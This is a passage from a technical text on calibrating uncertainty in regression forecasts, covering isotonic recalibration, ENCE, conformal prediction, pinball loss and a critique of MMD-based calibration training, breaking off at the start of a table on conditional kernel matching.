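Isotonic regression can make almost any forecasts look calibrated because it can always fit the points. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) object in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* that this includes forecasts whose variances are unrelated to the actual errors.

In one example, the forecasts need no recalibration. Every outcome comes from a standard normal distribution. For each case, the forecaster draws an unrelated number z from the same distribution and predicts a Cauchy distribution, a bell shape with very heavy tails, centred on 0 with scale |z|. The outcome divided by |z| has a standard Cauchy distribution, because the outcome and z are independent standard normal numbers, so the PIT is exactly uniform. The forecaster's 90% interval is ±6.3|z|, which contains 47% of outcomes when |z| is 0.1 and practically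 all of them when |z| is 1.

One experiment used 50,000 simulated cases in which the noise had a standard deviation between 0.1 and 1, depending on the input. A network learned to predict the outcome, but each predicted standard deviation was drawn at random between 1 and 10. Isotonic recalibration on 6,000 further cases reduced the calibration error from 0.5 to 0.0001. A network that had learned its standard deviations from the data had an error of 0.00006 after the same recalibration. The error was negligible for both networks, even though the first network's standard deviations were random.

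Levi and colleagues propose a different condition. Among cases with the same predicted variance σ², the mean squared error should equal σ². Distribution calibration implies this condition, since it holds for each forecast separately. To measure departures from it, they sort the cases by predicted standard deviation, divide them into N bins of equal size, and compute two quantities in each bin. RMV is the square root of the mean predicted variance, and RMSE is the square root of the mean squared error. The expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) is

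ENCE = (1/N) Σ |RMV − RMSE| / RMV

Suppose that the noise has a standard deviation of 1°C on half of all days and 3°C on the other half, and that a model predicts the mean correctly every day but chooses between these two standard deviations by coin toss. The RMSE is then √((1 + 9)/2) = 2.24°C for both predicted values. The relative error is 124% in the 1°C bin and 25% in the 3°C bin, so the ENCE is 75%.

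In the experiment, the random standard deviations had an ENCE of 84% before recalibration and 49% after it, while the learned ones had an ENCE of 2%. ENCE clearly separates the two networks, but a model that predicts a standard deviation of 2.24°C every day has an ENCE of zero, even though it does not distinguish quiet days from noisy ones. Levi and colleagues therefore also report how much the predicted standard deviations vary, as a fraction of their mean.

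Their remedy for miscalibration is to multiply every standard deviation by one constant s, chosen to minimize the NLL on held-out data. For normal forecasts the best constant has a simple formula:

s² = average of (y − μ)² / σ²

For the ten temperature forecasts, the squares of the misses, measured in standard deviations, average 2.86, so s = √2.86 ≈ 1.69. Scaling by s raises the standard deviation from 2°C to 3.4°C and lowers the NLL from 3.04 to 2.64, slightly better than the 2.66 from doubling the standard deviation.

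Levi and colleagues compared scaling with isotonic recalibration on an object detector, which draws boxes around cars and pedestrians in photographs. They trained it on everyday images and recalibrated it on road scenes. The scaling constants were between 1.1 and 1.2, and the table gives the ENCE for each box measurement.

| Measurement | Before | After scaling | After isotonic recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
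| Horizontal position | 16.5% | 8.3% | 6.0% |
| Vertical position | 25.4% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| Width | 24.4% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| Height | 12.6% | 5.7% | 11.2% |

The best reply to the objection is that, in these results, isotonic recalibration works about as well as scaling when the variances are already informative, even by the critics' own measure. Levi and colleagues accept this and say they object to the definition of calibration, not the algorithm. Kuleshov and colleagues had asked for sharpness as well as calibration.

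Scaling cannot fix random variances either; in the experiment, it lowered their ENCE only to 52.5%. Both methods apply the same correction to every forecast, so neither can identify which inputs are noisy. Recalibration maps that vary with the forecast can be designed for distribution calibration, but they need more data.

### Conformal prediction as recalibration

The isotonic map treats 20 held-out days as if they showed the exact distribution of the PIT. Split conformal prediction allows for the small sample. It works not only with absolute residuals but with any score that increases with the outcome, including the PIT. For a quantile at level p, one takes the score with rank p(n + 1), rounded up, among the n held-out cases. By the same ranking argument as for residuals, if ties have probability zero,

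P(new outcome is at or below the corrected quantile) = ⌈p(n + 1)⌉ / (n + 1) ≥ p

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 20 days and p = 0.9, the rank is 18.9, rounded up to 19. The nineteenth PIT value is 0.99, which puts the corrected quantile at 24.7°C. The isotonic map used the eighteenth value and gave 24.1°C. A new day stays at or below the eighteenth value with probability 18/21, or 86%, which is less than the stated 90%. With 1,000 held-out days the two methods are almost identical.

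Dheur and Ben Taieb prove that the map of Kuleshov and colleagues gives exactly the same quantiles as conformal prediction with the PIT as its score, if the map divides by n + 1 instead of n. Conformal prediction with other scores corrects the quantiles differently. In conformalized quantile regression, the score is the outcome minus the predicted quantile, so the method shifts that quantile by the same amount for every input.

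The guarantee requires no assumption about the model, but it requires the held-out cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The condition fails if, for example, the held-out days are from winter and the new day is in July. Some later conformal methods try to allow for such shifts.

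The guarantee also holds only on average, over both possible held-out sets and inputs. Coverage can fall short with a particular held-out set. With 20 independent days, the true coverage of the corrected 0.9 quantile varies between held-out sets with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. With 1,000 days, the standard deviation is about 1 point. Because the guarantee averages over inputs, the objection of Levi and colleagues applies here too, since conformal prediction would give valid coverage even with their random standard deviations.

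### Scores and their conflicts

The most direct scores compare stated and observed coverage at m interval levels p₁, …, pₘ:

average coverage error = (1/m) Σ |pⱼ − observed coverage at pⱼ|

maximum coverage error = the largest of these m gaps

In the ten-day example, the 50% intervals contained 30% of outcomes and the 80% intervals contained 50%. The average error over these two levels is 25 percentage points and the maximum is 30. Doubling the standard deviations changes the coverage to 50% and 90%, which reduces the average error to 5 points and the maximum to 10.

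Many authors use quantile levels instead of interval levels, and compare each level with the share of outcomes at or below the predicted quantile. This check is stricter because it also detects intervals that miss too many outcomes on one side and too few on the other.

Coverage errors do not penalize width. The coverage width-based criterion (CWC) includes both. It takes the average interval width as a fraction of the range of outcomes, and multiplies it by a penalty if coverage is below the stated level λ:

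CWC = relative width × (1 + e^(50(λ − coverage))) if coverage < λ, and relative width otherwise

For 95% intervals, the penalty multiplies the width by 2.6 if coverage is 94% and by 13 if it is 90%. The constant 50 is conventional. Intervals of zero width get a perfect score of zero even if they contain no outcomes, but in practice the penalty is so steep that only extremely narrow intervals could benefit from this.

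In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026) compared 13 scores on 16 real and 10 synthetic data sets. They trained an ensemble of five small networks on each data set, then ranked the data sets by each score. The rankings split the scores into two main groups, so the scores do not all measure the same thing. The first group contained the proper scoring rules, prediction error and sharpness. The second contained scores that count outcomes at several levels or in bins, including coverage error and, less closely, ENCE. On the real data, some correlations between the groups were negative. The model for one data set ranked among the best by the proper scores but last by the binned scores.

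Some of this conflict is expected, because even a perfectly calibrated model can have a poor CRPS on a noisy data set. Wibbeke and colleagues also applied four recalibration methods to the models for the real data and counted score changes of more than 3%. For nearly every combination of data set and method, at least one score improved and another got worse. Noise cannot explain this result, because they compared each model with itself before and after recalibration. Since the scores disagree, researchers could make a method look successful by choosing which one to report.

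Wibbeke and colleagues tested the scores on simulated forecasts with known errors. They drew each predicted mean from a normal distribution around the true outcome, using the predicted standard deviation, and then distorted the forecasts in four ways. In the hardest test, they multiplied the means by factors from 0.9 to 1.1 and the standard deviations by factors from 1.1 to 0.9. CWC and ENCE detected the distortions most reliably. Wibbeke and colleagues recommend ENCE for general use because CWC checks only one level and needs a penalty constant. They advise using at least 500 to 1,000 cases because the scores were unstable on smaller data sets.

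Wibbeke and colleagues' case against the other scores is weaker than it looks. When they multiplied all the predicted means by 0.9, most of the proper scores improved, which they count as a mistake. But shrinking a noisy prediction can bring it closer to the truth, and then the score should improve. For example, if the true outcome is 10 and the prediction's error has mean zero and a standard deviation of 5, the mean squared error is 25. Multiplying the prediction by 0.9 reduces this to 0.81 × 25 + 1 = 21.25.

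The test also used normally distributed errors, but real errors often have heavier tails. Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, examined nine sets of predictions of chemical and material properties, several with very heavy tails. A few cases then dominate a mean of squares and make it unreliable. If 99 errors in a bin are 1 and the hundredth is 20, the RMSE is 2.2 instead of 1. Pernot simulated perfectly calibrated data sets of 5,000 cases and compared the RMV with the RMSE over all cases. With heavy tails, the RMV was too large on average, as if the model were underconfident. ENCE makes the same comparison within bins, which hold fewer cases, so Pernot expects it to have the same problem.

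Pernot finds it safer to divide each error by its predicted standard deviation first and check that the average square is 1. This statistic was reliable in the simulations except when the divided errors themselves had very heavy tails. But it averages over all cases, and scaling by s always sets it to 1 on the held-out data. In the coin-toss example, scaling changes the predicted standard deviations to 1.67°C and 5°C. The average square is then exactly 1, but the ENCE is still 45%. Computing the average square separately in each bin addresses this weakness.

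ENCE values are also hard to interpret on their own. A calibrated model does not score zero on a finite sample, because chance differences between RMV and RMSE do not cancel. With 100 normally distributed errors in each bin, chance alone produces an ENCE of about 6%. *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023) shows that using isotonic regression to correct the variances themselves gives many cases exactly the same variance, which makes the division into bins partly arbitrary.

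No single score is adequate for all these purposes. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2026), which concerns optical measurements of the pulse, uses ENCE alongside the CRPS and two measures of coverage. A useful combination is a proper score for overall quality, coverage at several levels, and a binned comparison of errors with predicted variances. Outcomes simulated from the forecasts can then show what results chance alone would produce.

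### Correcting during training or afterwards

Regularization methods try to make recalibration unnecessary by adding a penalty for miscalibration to the training loss. One penalty proposed by Dheur and Ben Taieb sorts the PIT values of the N training cases, Z₁ ≤ … ≤ Z_N, and measures their distance from even spacing:

penalty = (1/N) Σ |Zᵢ − i/(N + 1)|

In 2023, Dheur and Ben Taieb published what was then the largest study of calibration in neural regression. It covered 57 data sets, with 135 to 50,000 training cases each, and three kinds of network. Two kinds output a mixture of three normal distributions; one was trained on the NLL and the other on the CRPS. The third kind output 64 quantiles. Dheur and Ben Taieb used 65% of each data set for training, 10% for choosing settings, 15% for recalibration and 10% for testing, and repeated the experiment with five random splits.

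Without correction, the networks were often miscalibrated. On most data sets, the average calibration error of the network trained on the NLL was larger than any of 10,000 values simulated for a perfectly calibrated model. Regularization reduced the error, but recalibration and conformal prediction reduced it significantly more for all three kinds of network. Dheur and Ben Taieb attribute the larger reduction to the finite-sample guarantee.

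Recalibration improved the calibration of the mixture networks but gave a worse CRPS than regularization. It also affected the NLL: the staircase map made it infinite, the piecewise linear map raised it substantially, and a smooth map raised it much less. Regularizing the network trained on the NLL improved calibration without significantly harming the CRPS, NLL or sharpness. This comparison somewhat favours regularization, because Dheur and Ben Taieb chose the penalty's weight so that the CRPS on the validation data rose by at most 10%, and set no such limit for recalibration. For the quantile network, conformalized quantile regression was better than regularization on both calibration and CRPS.

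Adding a regularization penalty to a network that would also be recalibrated did not significantly improve its calibration and tended to worsen the other scores. Fitting the recalibration map on the training data, which leaves more data for training, gave sharper forecasts but worse calibration than fitting it on a held-out set, though still better calibration than regularization. These results come from tabular data and small networks, with three hidden layers of 100 units, so the ranking of methods may not hold for large networks or for images.

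### When a lower loss means worse calibration

Networks that output quantiles usually learn them from the pinball loss. For a predicted quantile q at level τ, the loss is

(1 − τ)(q − y) if y ≤ q, and τ(y − q) if y > q

At τ = 0.9, the pinball loss is nine times as large for an outcome 1°C above the predicted quantile as for one 1°C below it. The expected loss is lowest at the true 0.9 quantile, so the pinball loss is a proper score. However, *Beyond Pinball Loss* (Chung, Char and colleagues, 2020) proves that for any model calibrated on a finite data set, another model has a lower pinball loss on the same data but worse calibration.

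The proof changes a single prediction. Suppose a model's 0.9 quantiles are calibrated on ten days, so that nine outcomes are at or below their quantiles and one is 2°C above. The day with the higher outcome contributes 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the loss. Raising only that day's quantile by 3°C puts it 1°C above the outcome and reduces the day's loss to 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. But all ten outcomes are now at or below their quantiles, so the observed share is 100% instead of 90%. The same change is possible at every quantile level.

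As with overfitting on the NLL, this does not contradict the properness of the loss, because the altered model uses an outcome it has already seen. Ordinary safeguards against overfitting did not solve the problem in a simulation by Chung and colleagues. The loss on test data kept falling while calibration on the same data got worse. When early stopping on validation data would have ended training, the forecasts were sharper than the true noise allowed, and Chung and colleagues report that regularization did not fix this. This can happen because the pinball loss, like any proper score, can improve through sharpness while calibration gets worse.

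Their solution is to train on a sum of separate calibration and sharpness terms, weighted by the user. Training on the calibration term alone may lead to the constant forecaster. They tested this loss on ten measurements from a nuclear fusion device, each predicted from 468 inputs. Compared with the pinball loss, it gave a lower average calibration error for eight of the ten measurements but less sharp forecasts for all ten.

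Chung and colleagues also tried a method that avoids the pinball loss. It estimates quantiles from the residuals of nearby cases and then trains a network to reproduce them. On eight small public data sets, this method had the lowest average calibration error on seven. It also ranked best on the pinball loss, ahead of a network trained to minimize that loss. The pinball loss may therefore work better for scoring predictions on new data than for training. With 468 inputs, however, they judged the nearby-case method too computationally demanding and statistically too difficult, because it depends on finding enough similar cases.

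## Calibrated regression by maximum mean discrepancy

Coverage and the PIT compare each outcome with its own forecast. Another approach compares the set of outcomes that occurred with a set drawn at random from the model's forecasts. If the two sets differ systematically, some of the forecasts must be wrong, and training can reduce the difference. Cui, Hu and Zhu (2020) built a calibration method on this idea in *Calibrated Reliable Regression using Maximum Mean Discrepancy*. They train a network to minimize the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between the two sets.

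### Kernels and mean embeddings

A kernel k(a, b) measures how similar two objects are. For numbers, a common choice is the Gaussian kernel, also called the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / (2w²))

The kernel equals 1 when a = b and falls towards 0 as a and b move apart. The width w controls how fast it falls. With w = 1, the similarity is 0.61 for numbers that are 1 apart and 0.14 for numbers that are 2 apart.

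The mean embedding of a distribution is a curve that gives, for each number t, the average similarity between t and a random draw from the distribution. For a sample, this amounts to placing a bump on every point and averaging the bumps. The MMD is the distance between two such curves, measured in the space of functions that the kernel generates (its reproducing kernel Hilbert space). The squared distance depends only on average similarities:

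MMD² = E k(Y, Y′) + E k(Ŷ, Ŷ′) − 2 E k(Y, Ŷ)

Here Y and Y′ are independent outcomes, and Ŷ and Ŷ′ are independent draws from the forecasts. The first term is the average similarity between two outcomes, and the second is the average similarity between two draws. The third subtracts twice the average similarity between an outcome and a draw.

The name comes from an equivalent definition. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) defines the MMD as the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, over all functions of limited size in this space. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. Some simpler kernels lack this property. With k(a, b) = ab, the squared MMD is the squared difference between the means, so it doesn't detect any other difference.

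### A calculation by hand

Suppose the outcomes are 0 and 2, and the draws from the forecasts are 1 and 1. Both samples have a mean of 1. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the average similarities are:

| Comparison | Similarities | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes with outcomes | 1, 0.1353, 0.1353, 1 | 0.5677 |
| Forecasts with forecasts | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Outcomes with forecasts | 0.6065, four times | 0.6065 |

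The squared MMD is 0.5677 + 1 − 2 × 0.6065 ≈ 0.355. It is well above zero because the outcomes are spread out and the forecasts are not.

This version of the estimate includes the similarity of each number to itself, which keeps the estimate at or above zero but makes it too large on average. Leaving out these self-pairs makes the estimate correct on average over many samples, but individual estimates can be negative, even though a squared distance cannot. Here the result would be 0.1353 + 1 − 1.2131 = −0.078.

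The result also depends strongly on the kernel's width. In the same example, the squared MMD is 1.5 for a width of 0.1 and 0.00007 for a width of 10. Any two different numbers count as completely unlike under a very narrow kernel and as nearly the same under a very wide one. Summing kernels of several widths makes the choice less critical, as long as some of them suit the data.

### Two stages of training

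The method starts from a heteroscedastic network with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x).

1. Train the network on the normal NLL until it converges.
2. Take N training cases and draw one outcome from each forecast: ŷᵢ = μ(xᵢ) + σ(xᵢ)zᵢ, where zᵢ is a standard normal random number.
3. Compute the squared MMD between the N real outcomes and the N drawn ones, self-pairs included:

   loss = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ [k(yᵢ, yⱼ) + k(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) − 2k(yᵢ, ŷⱼ)]

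4. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce this loss, and repeat from step 2 until it converges.

Writing each draw as a function of the mean and standard deviation lets the gradient of the loss reach the network's parameters. *Calibration by Distribution Matching* (Marx, Zalouk and Ermon, 2023) states that training on an MMD requires this.

Unlike isotonic recalibration, the second stage changes the network itself, including its predicted means, and reuses the training data instead of a held-out set. Cui and colleagues also contrast their method, which trains one network to provide intervals at every level, with earlier training penalties that target a single level and require retraining for any other.

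The kernel is a sum of six Gaussian kernels with widths 1, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Cui and colleagues scaled their data to lie between 0 and 1, and if this included the outcomes, all six kernels are wide. Even the narrowest gives a similarity of at least 0.61 to any two outcomes. For wide kernels, a series expansion shows which differences affect the loss most:

MMD² ≈ (difference in means)² / w²

and, when the means are equal,

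MMD² ≈ ¾ (difference in variances)² / w⁴

Differences in shape have even less effect. With a kernel width of 1, the squared MMD between two normal distributions with the same mean and standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2 is 0.0006. It is about 0.000002 between a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a pair of equal spikes with the same mean and variance. In theory the kernel detects every difference, but in practice this loss mostly compares the pooled means and variances.

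Other papers that use the MMD choose the kernel widths based on the data. *Removal of Batch Effects using Distribution-Matching Residual Networks* (Shaham, Stanton and colleagues, 2018) sets them to half, one and two times a typical distance between neighbouring points.

### Results on nine data sets

Cui and colleagues tested the method on five time series and four ordinary regression data sets. For the time series, they used a recurrent network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, to predict each hour from the previous five. They trained it on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest. For the regression data, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 units on a random 80% of the cases. All results are averages over five runs.

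The table gives the average coverage error as a fraction. A deep ensemble combines the forecasts of several separately trained heteroscedastic networks. The last column is an estimate of the error, about 0.31/√n, that chance alone would produce for a perfectly calibrated model with n independent test cases.

| Data set | Uncorrected network | Isotonic recalibration | Deep ensemble | MMD training | Chance alone |
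|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 0.102 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.017 | 0.003 |
| Bike sharing | 0.054 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Uber pickups | 0.078 | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| Fine particles (PM2.5) | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Air quality | 0.058 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| Power plant | 0.094 | 0.062 | 0.084 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Protein structure | 0.042 | 0.014 | 0.049 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
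| Naval propulsion | 0.038 | 0.021 | 0.270 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Wine | 0.041 | 0.083 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.010 |

MMD training had the lowest average and maximum errors of these methods on all nine data sets, and its average error was still the lowest when four other methods were included. On the bike-sharing data, which record hourly rentals in Washington, D.C., the maximum error fell from 8.9 percentage points for the uncorrected network to 1.9. On the power plant and wine data, the average error is about as low as can be measured with test sets of that size.

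Calibration improved with little loss of accuracy. The root mean squared error of the predicted means was lower than the uncorrected network's on five data sets, higher on two, and the same on two at the reported precision. For bike sharing it fell from 40.7 to 37.9 rentals, and for protein structure it rose from 4.34 to 4.56. Cui and colleagues report interval widths only for the time series. The average width changed by less than 5% on each of these data sets and decreased on all except bike sharing.

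The comparison is probably unfair to isotonic recalibration. On the wine data, recalibration doubled the error from 0.041 to 0.083. A recalibration map fitted to about a thousand fresh cases should leave an error of around 0.014, because only chance variation in those cases and in the test set would remain. Cui and colleagues describe a split into training and test data but no held-out set for recalibration. They may have fitted the map to the training data, which Dheur and Ben Taieb found to give worse calibration. Still, the low errors of MMD training do not depend on how well its competitors were set up.

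It is less certain that the MMD loss itself produced the improvement. The second stage gives the network extra training, and no network in the comparison received the same amount of extra training on the likelihood. On the Uber data, the average interval width and the root mean squared error both fell by about 4 to 5%, so the intervals' overall scale relative to the errors hardly changed, yet the coverage error dropped from 0.078 to 0.008. The improvement must therefore come from changes to individual forecasts that do not show up in these averages, and a loss on pooled samples does not directly control those changes.

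The networks were also small, though Cui and colleagues reply that they are close in size to those in earlier work on regression. They also varied the depth from one to six hidden layers on the wine data. They report that the calibration error stayed low and that, for the deeper networks, their method took less computing time than an ensemble.

### The theorem and its gap

Cui and colleagues support the method with a theorem stating that minimizing the MMD loss leads to quantile calibration as the number of cases N grows. The theorem assumes that the predictive distribution Q is flexible enough to approximate the true distribution P, and that the cases are independent draws from one distribution.

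The proof has two steps. First, the MMD is zero only if P = Q, so minimizing it makes Q match P. Second, if P = Q, each predicted p-quantile is the true p-quantile, so a share p of the outcomes falls at or below it.

Each step is correct, but for a different meaning of P and Q. In the first step, P and Q must be the pooled distributions of real and drawn outcomes, because the loss compares only those. In the second, they must be the distributions at each input, because each input has its own predicted quantiles. Equal pooled distributions do not imply equal distributions at each input.

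The loss enforces marginal calibration, as the classification by Marx and colleagues confirms. To enforce quantile calibration, a loss would have to compare PIT values instead of outcomes.

The two meanings of P and Q coincide when the model issues the same forecast for every input, as a climatological forecaster does. Gneiting and colleagues show that marginal and quantile calibration are then essentially equivalent, so the theorem holds for such a model.

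The independence assumption is a separate weakness because successive hours in a time series are not independent. Five of the nine data sets are time series, so the theorem would not cover them even if its proof were complete.

### The sign-reversed forecaster

A standard example shows how wrong a forecaster with zero MMD can be. The input X is drawn from N(0, 1) and the outcome Y from N(X, 1), so the ideal forecast is N(X, 1). A sign-reversed forecaster predicts N(−X, 1), so it forecasts low values when high ones are likely. Gneiting and colleagues introduced this forecaster as "sign-biased" and showed that it is marginally calibrated but not quantile calibrated. *Combining Predictive Distributions* adds that the forecaster's predictions are not ideal relative to any body of information.

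Because X and −X have the same distribution, the drawn outcomes follow N(0, 2), exactly like the real ones. The MMD between the two distributions is zero for any kernel. But the error of the predicted mean is

Y − (−X) = Y + X = 2X + noise

and its variance is 4 + 1 = 5, although the forecaster states a variance of 1. The 90% interval extends 1.645 on either side of the predicted mean, which is only 1.645/√5 = 0.74 standard deviations of the actual error. It contains the outcome 54% of the time. The PIT histogram is strongly U-shaped, with 57% of the values in the two outer tenths instead of 20%.

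The theorem's assumption about flexibility does not exclude this forecaster. A network that can output N(X, 1) can also output N(−X, 1), and both have the same loss in the limit of unlimited data. The forecast N(aX, 2 − a²) has zero MMD for every a between −√2 and √2, since the variance of its mean and its stated variance add up to 2. The table shows some of these forecasts, and its last column is explained below.

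| a | Forecast | Coverage of 90% intervals | Expected loss in a batch of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | N(−X, 1), sign-reversed | 54% | 0.0124 |
| 0 | N(0, 2), climatological | 90% | 0.0111 |
| 0.5 | N(0.5X, 1.75) | 95% | 0.0100 |
| 1 | N(X, 1), ideal | 90% | 0.0085 |
| 1.2 | N(1.2X, 0.56) | 77% | 0.0076 |
| √2 | exactly √2·X | 0% | 0.0064 |

At a = √2, the forecaster predicts a single number with no uncertainty and is always wrong, yet its predictions have the same pooled distribution as the outcomes.

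Training uses finite batches, and there the loss does distinguish between these forecasters. The real and drawn outcomes in a batch belong to the same inputs, so the sum over pairs includes the similarity of each outcome to a draw from its own forecast. When the MMD between the full distributions is zero, the expected loss in a batch of N cases is

(2 − 2 E k(Y, Ŷ)) / N, where Y and Ŷ belong to the same input

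The last column of the table gives this quantity for a Gaussian kernel of width 1. The sign-reversed forecaster has a higher expected loss than the ideal one, which partly supports the method. This term favours accurate means, so it may also help explain why the prediction error often fell in the second stage. But it also favours small variances, and within this family it is lowest for the forecaster with no uncertainty. It shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so a theorem about large N cannot rely on it.

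### When matching the pooled variance is enough

Since the loss mostly compares pooled means and variances, it is worth asking when matching them gives the right amount of uncertainty. Write M for the predicted mean, which varies from input to input. The variance of outcomes drawn from the forecasts is the variance of M plus the average predicted variance. If it matches the variance of the real outcomes, then

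average predicted variance = Var(Y) − Var(M)

If the predicted means are also unbiased overall, meaning that M and Y have the same average, the average squared error is

average squared error = Var(Y) + Var(M) − 2 Cov(Y, M)

Let b = Cov(Y, M) / Var(M), which is the slope of the line one gets by regressing the outcomes on the predicted means. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

average squared error − average predicted variance = 2(1 − b) Var(M)

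The average predicted variance is therefore correct exactly when the slope is one, unless the model predicts the same mean everywhere, in which case Var(M) = 0 and the slope is undefined. The predicted means vary too much when the slope is below one, making the model overconfident, and too little when it is above one, making the model underconfident. In the family above, the slope is 1/a. For the sign-reversed forecaster it is −1, so the formula gives a gap of 2 × 2 × 1 = 4, the difference between the actual error variance of 5 and the stated variance of 1.

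Ordinary estimation errors also lower the slope. Suppose that daily maximum temperatures have a variance of 25, of which 21 is predictable and 4 is noise, and that a model's predicted mean differs from the true mean by an error with a variance of 2, unrelated to the weather. The predicted mean then has variance Var(M) = 21 + 2 = 23, so matching the pooled variance leaves an average predicted variance of 25 − 23 = 2. The average squared error is 4 + 2 = 6. The error in the mean should have raised the predicted variance from 4 to 6, but matching lowered it to 2. If the model predicts this same variance every day and the errors are normal, its 90% intervals cover 66% of outcomes.

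Accurate models are especially sensitive to the slope, because their predicted variance is a small difference between two large numbers. On the Uber data, the network's means accounted for 96.7% of the variance of the outcomes. At that accuracy, if the slope were 0.99 and the pooled variances matched exactly, 90% intervals of constant width would cover only about 70% of outcomes. The actual coverage was much better, so either the slope was extremely close to one or the second stage did not match the variances exactly. An inexact match is plausible because the loss is so flat. For scaled outcomes with a standard deviation of 0.2, the mismatch in pooled variance that separates these intervals from correct ones would change the loss by less than a millionth.

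A slope of one guarantees only that the average predicted variance is correct. Suppose half the inputs are quiet, with outcomes from N(0, 1), half are noisy, with outcomes from N(0, 9), and a forecaster swaps the two distributions. The pooled distribution is unchanged, so the MMD is zero, and the average predicted variance is 5, the correct value. But the 90% prediction intervals contain practically every outcome for the quiet inputs and only 42% for the noisy ones. Overall coverage is 71%, so the forecasts are not even quantile calibrated.

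### What the likelihood stage contributes

The best defence of the method is that it never starts from a sign-reversed or swapped forecaster, because its first stage trains on the NLL, which compares each forecast with its own outcome. The sign-reversed forecaster has an expected NLL of 3.42, against 1.42 for the ideal one, so this training would move the network away from sign reversal.

The first stage also brings the slope close to one. The true mean of the outcome at each input always satisfies the condition, because what remains after subtracting it is uncorrelated with it. A network that has found the minimum of the NLL satisfies a similar condition even if its means are imperfect. The last layer is linear, so the network could multiply all its predicted means by a constant. At the minimum, no such change lowers the loss, which requires

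Σ μ(xᵢ)(yᵢ − μ(xᵢ)) / σ²(xᵢ) = 0

The network could also add a constant to all its means, which gives the same equation without the factor μ(xᵢ). Together, the two equations mean that regressing the outcomes on the predicted means, with each case weighted by 1/σ²(xᵢ), gives a slope of exactly one. Cui and colleagues also penalized large network weights, which shifts the slope slightly.

The starting point of training also matters in a different kind of calibration. Shaham and colleagues trained networks to remove the differences between measurements of the same patient's blood cells on two days, by transforming one day's measurements so that their MMD from the other day's was small. For one patient, two types of network reduced the MMD from 0.56 to 0.17 and 0.18. The first type started close to the identity, which leaves every cell unchanged, and it moved the killer T cells to the right place.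 The second started from ordinary random weights and moved them to the wrong place. Shaham and colleagues conclude that a low MMD is not sufficient and that the transformation also has to stay close to the identity.

For calibrated regression, the corresponding safeguard is to stay close to the first-stage solution. But the second stage drops the likelihood from the loss, so only the small learning rate, the number of steps and the finite-batch term limit how far the network moves. In the family above, the network could go from a = 1 to a = 1.2 without increasing the MMD, and coverage would fall from 90% to 77%.

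The slope condition also holds only on the training data, where it is compatible with severe overfitting. Suppose a large network has memorized its training outcomes and predicts variances of zero. Every draw from its forecasts then equals the real outcome, and the MMD loss is zero in every batch. The second stage therefore cannot correct this overconfidence, whereas isotonic recalibration on held-out data would reveal it. The good test results suggest that the small networks of Cui and colleagues did not overfit in this way, but those results are weaker evidence for networks large enough to memorize their training data.

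### The reviewers' objections

The NeurIPS reviews of *Calibrated Reliable Regression using Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2020) raise part of this problem. Cui and colleagues had first described their aim as calibration "at the distribution level", but the third reviewer objected that the paper defined only quantile calibration, which is weaker. The reviewer also pointed out that the method computes a single MMD for the whole data set, while distribution calibration would require a separate comparison for each predicted distribution.

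Cui and colleagues conceded the point about the definition, and the reviewer raised the score. In the published version, they claim calibration at the "global quantile level", but a pooled MMD does not ensure quantile calibration either. The sign-reversed forecaster is also a counterexample to the revised claim, and the theorem's proof did not change.

The first reviewer had three main concerns. The theorem assumes that the model can represent the true distribution, which is rarely true in practice. The experiments used only small networks, although earlier work had attributed miscalibration to the size of modern networks. The paper also did not compare its method with corrections applied after training. The reviewer questioned the claim that the method was "essentially different" from such corrections, since the second stage can be applied to any trained heteroscedastic network. In response,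 Cui and colleagues added isotonic recalibration to the experiments and accepted that their method is also post-processing. They kept the theorem's assumption, and suggested mixtures of distributions where a normal forecast is too restrictive.

The second reviewer asked how much data is enough. Cui and colleagues answered that the error in the estimated MMD shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, and left a bound for their own method to future work. Such a bound would concern the pooled distributions, so it would not close the gap in the proof. All four reviewers supported publication, and the NeurIPS meta-reviewer urged Cui and colleagues to follow the detailed suggestions of the first and third.

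The theorem's reasoning would be sound if the loss compared the distributions at each input instead of the pooled distributions. *Neural Generative Distributional Regression* (2026) defines an MMD loss of this kind. Because real data rarely contain several outcomes for the same input, such a loss must use information from other inputs.

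## Matching distributions conditionally with kernels

The pooled MMD ignores which input or forecast each outcome belongs to, so errors in some cases can cancel errors in others. Conditioning on a variable Z, such as the input or the forecast, limits this cancellation. The conditional test compares the real pairs (Z, Y) with pairs (Z, Ŷ), where Ŷ is drawn from the forecast for the same case. Since Z is the same in both sets, the pairs have the same distribution exactly when Y and Ŷ have the same distribution given Z.

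### Adding a conditioning variable

The kernel for pairs is usually a product of a kernel for Z and a kernel for outcomes:

k((z, y), (z′, y′)) = k_Z(z, z′) · k_Y(y, y′)

Two pairs are similar only if both their conditioning values and their outcomes are similar. Outcomes that are too high after one forecast therefore cannot cancel out outcomes that are too low after a very different forecast.

The table gives the squared MMD for three forecasters from earlier sections. The sign-reversed forecaster predicts N(−X, 1) instead of N(X, 1). The swapped and constant forecasters are for the case where half the inputs are quiet and half are noisy.

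| Forecaster | No conditioning | Given the forecast | Given the input |
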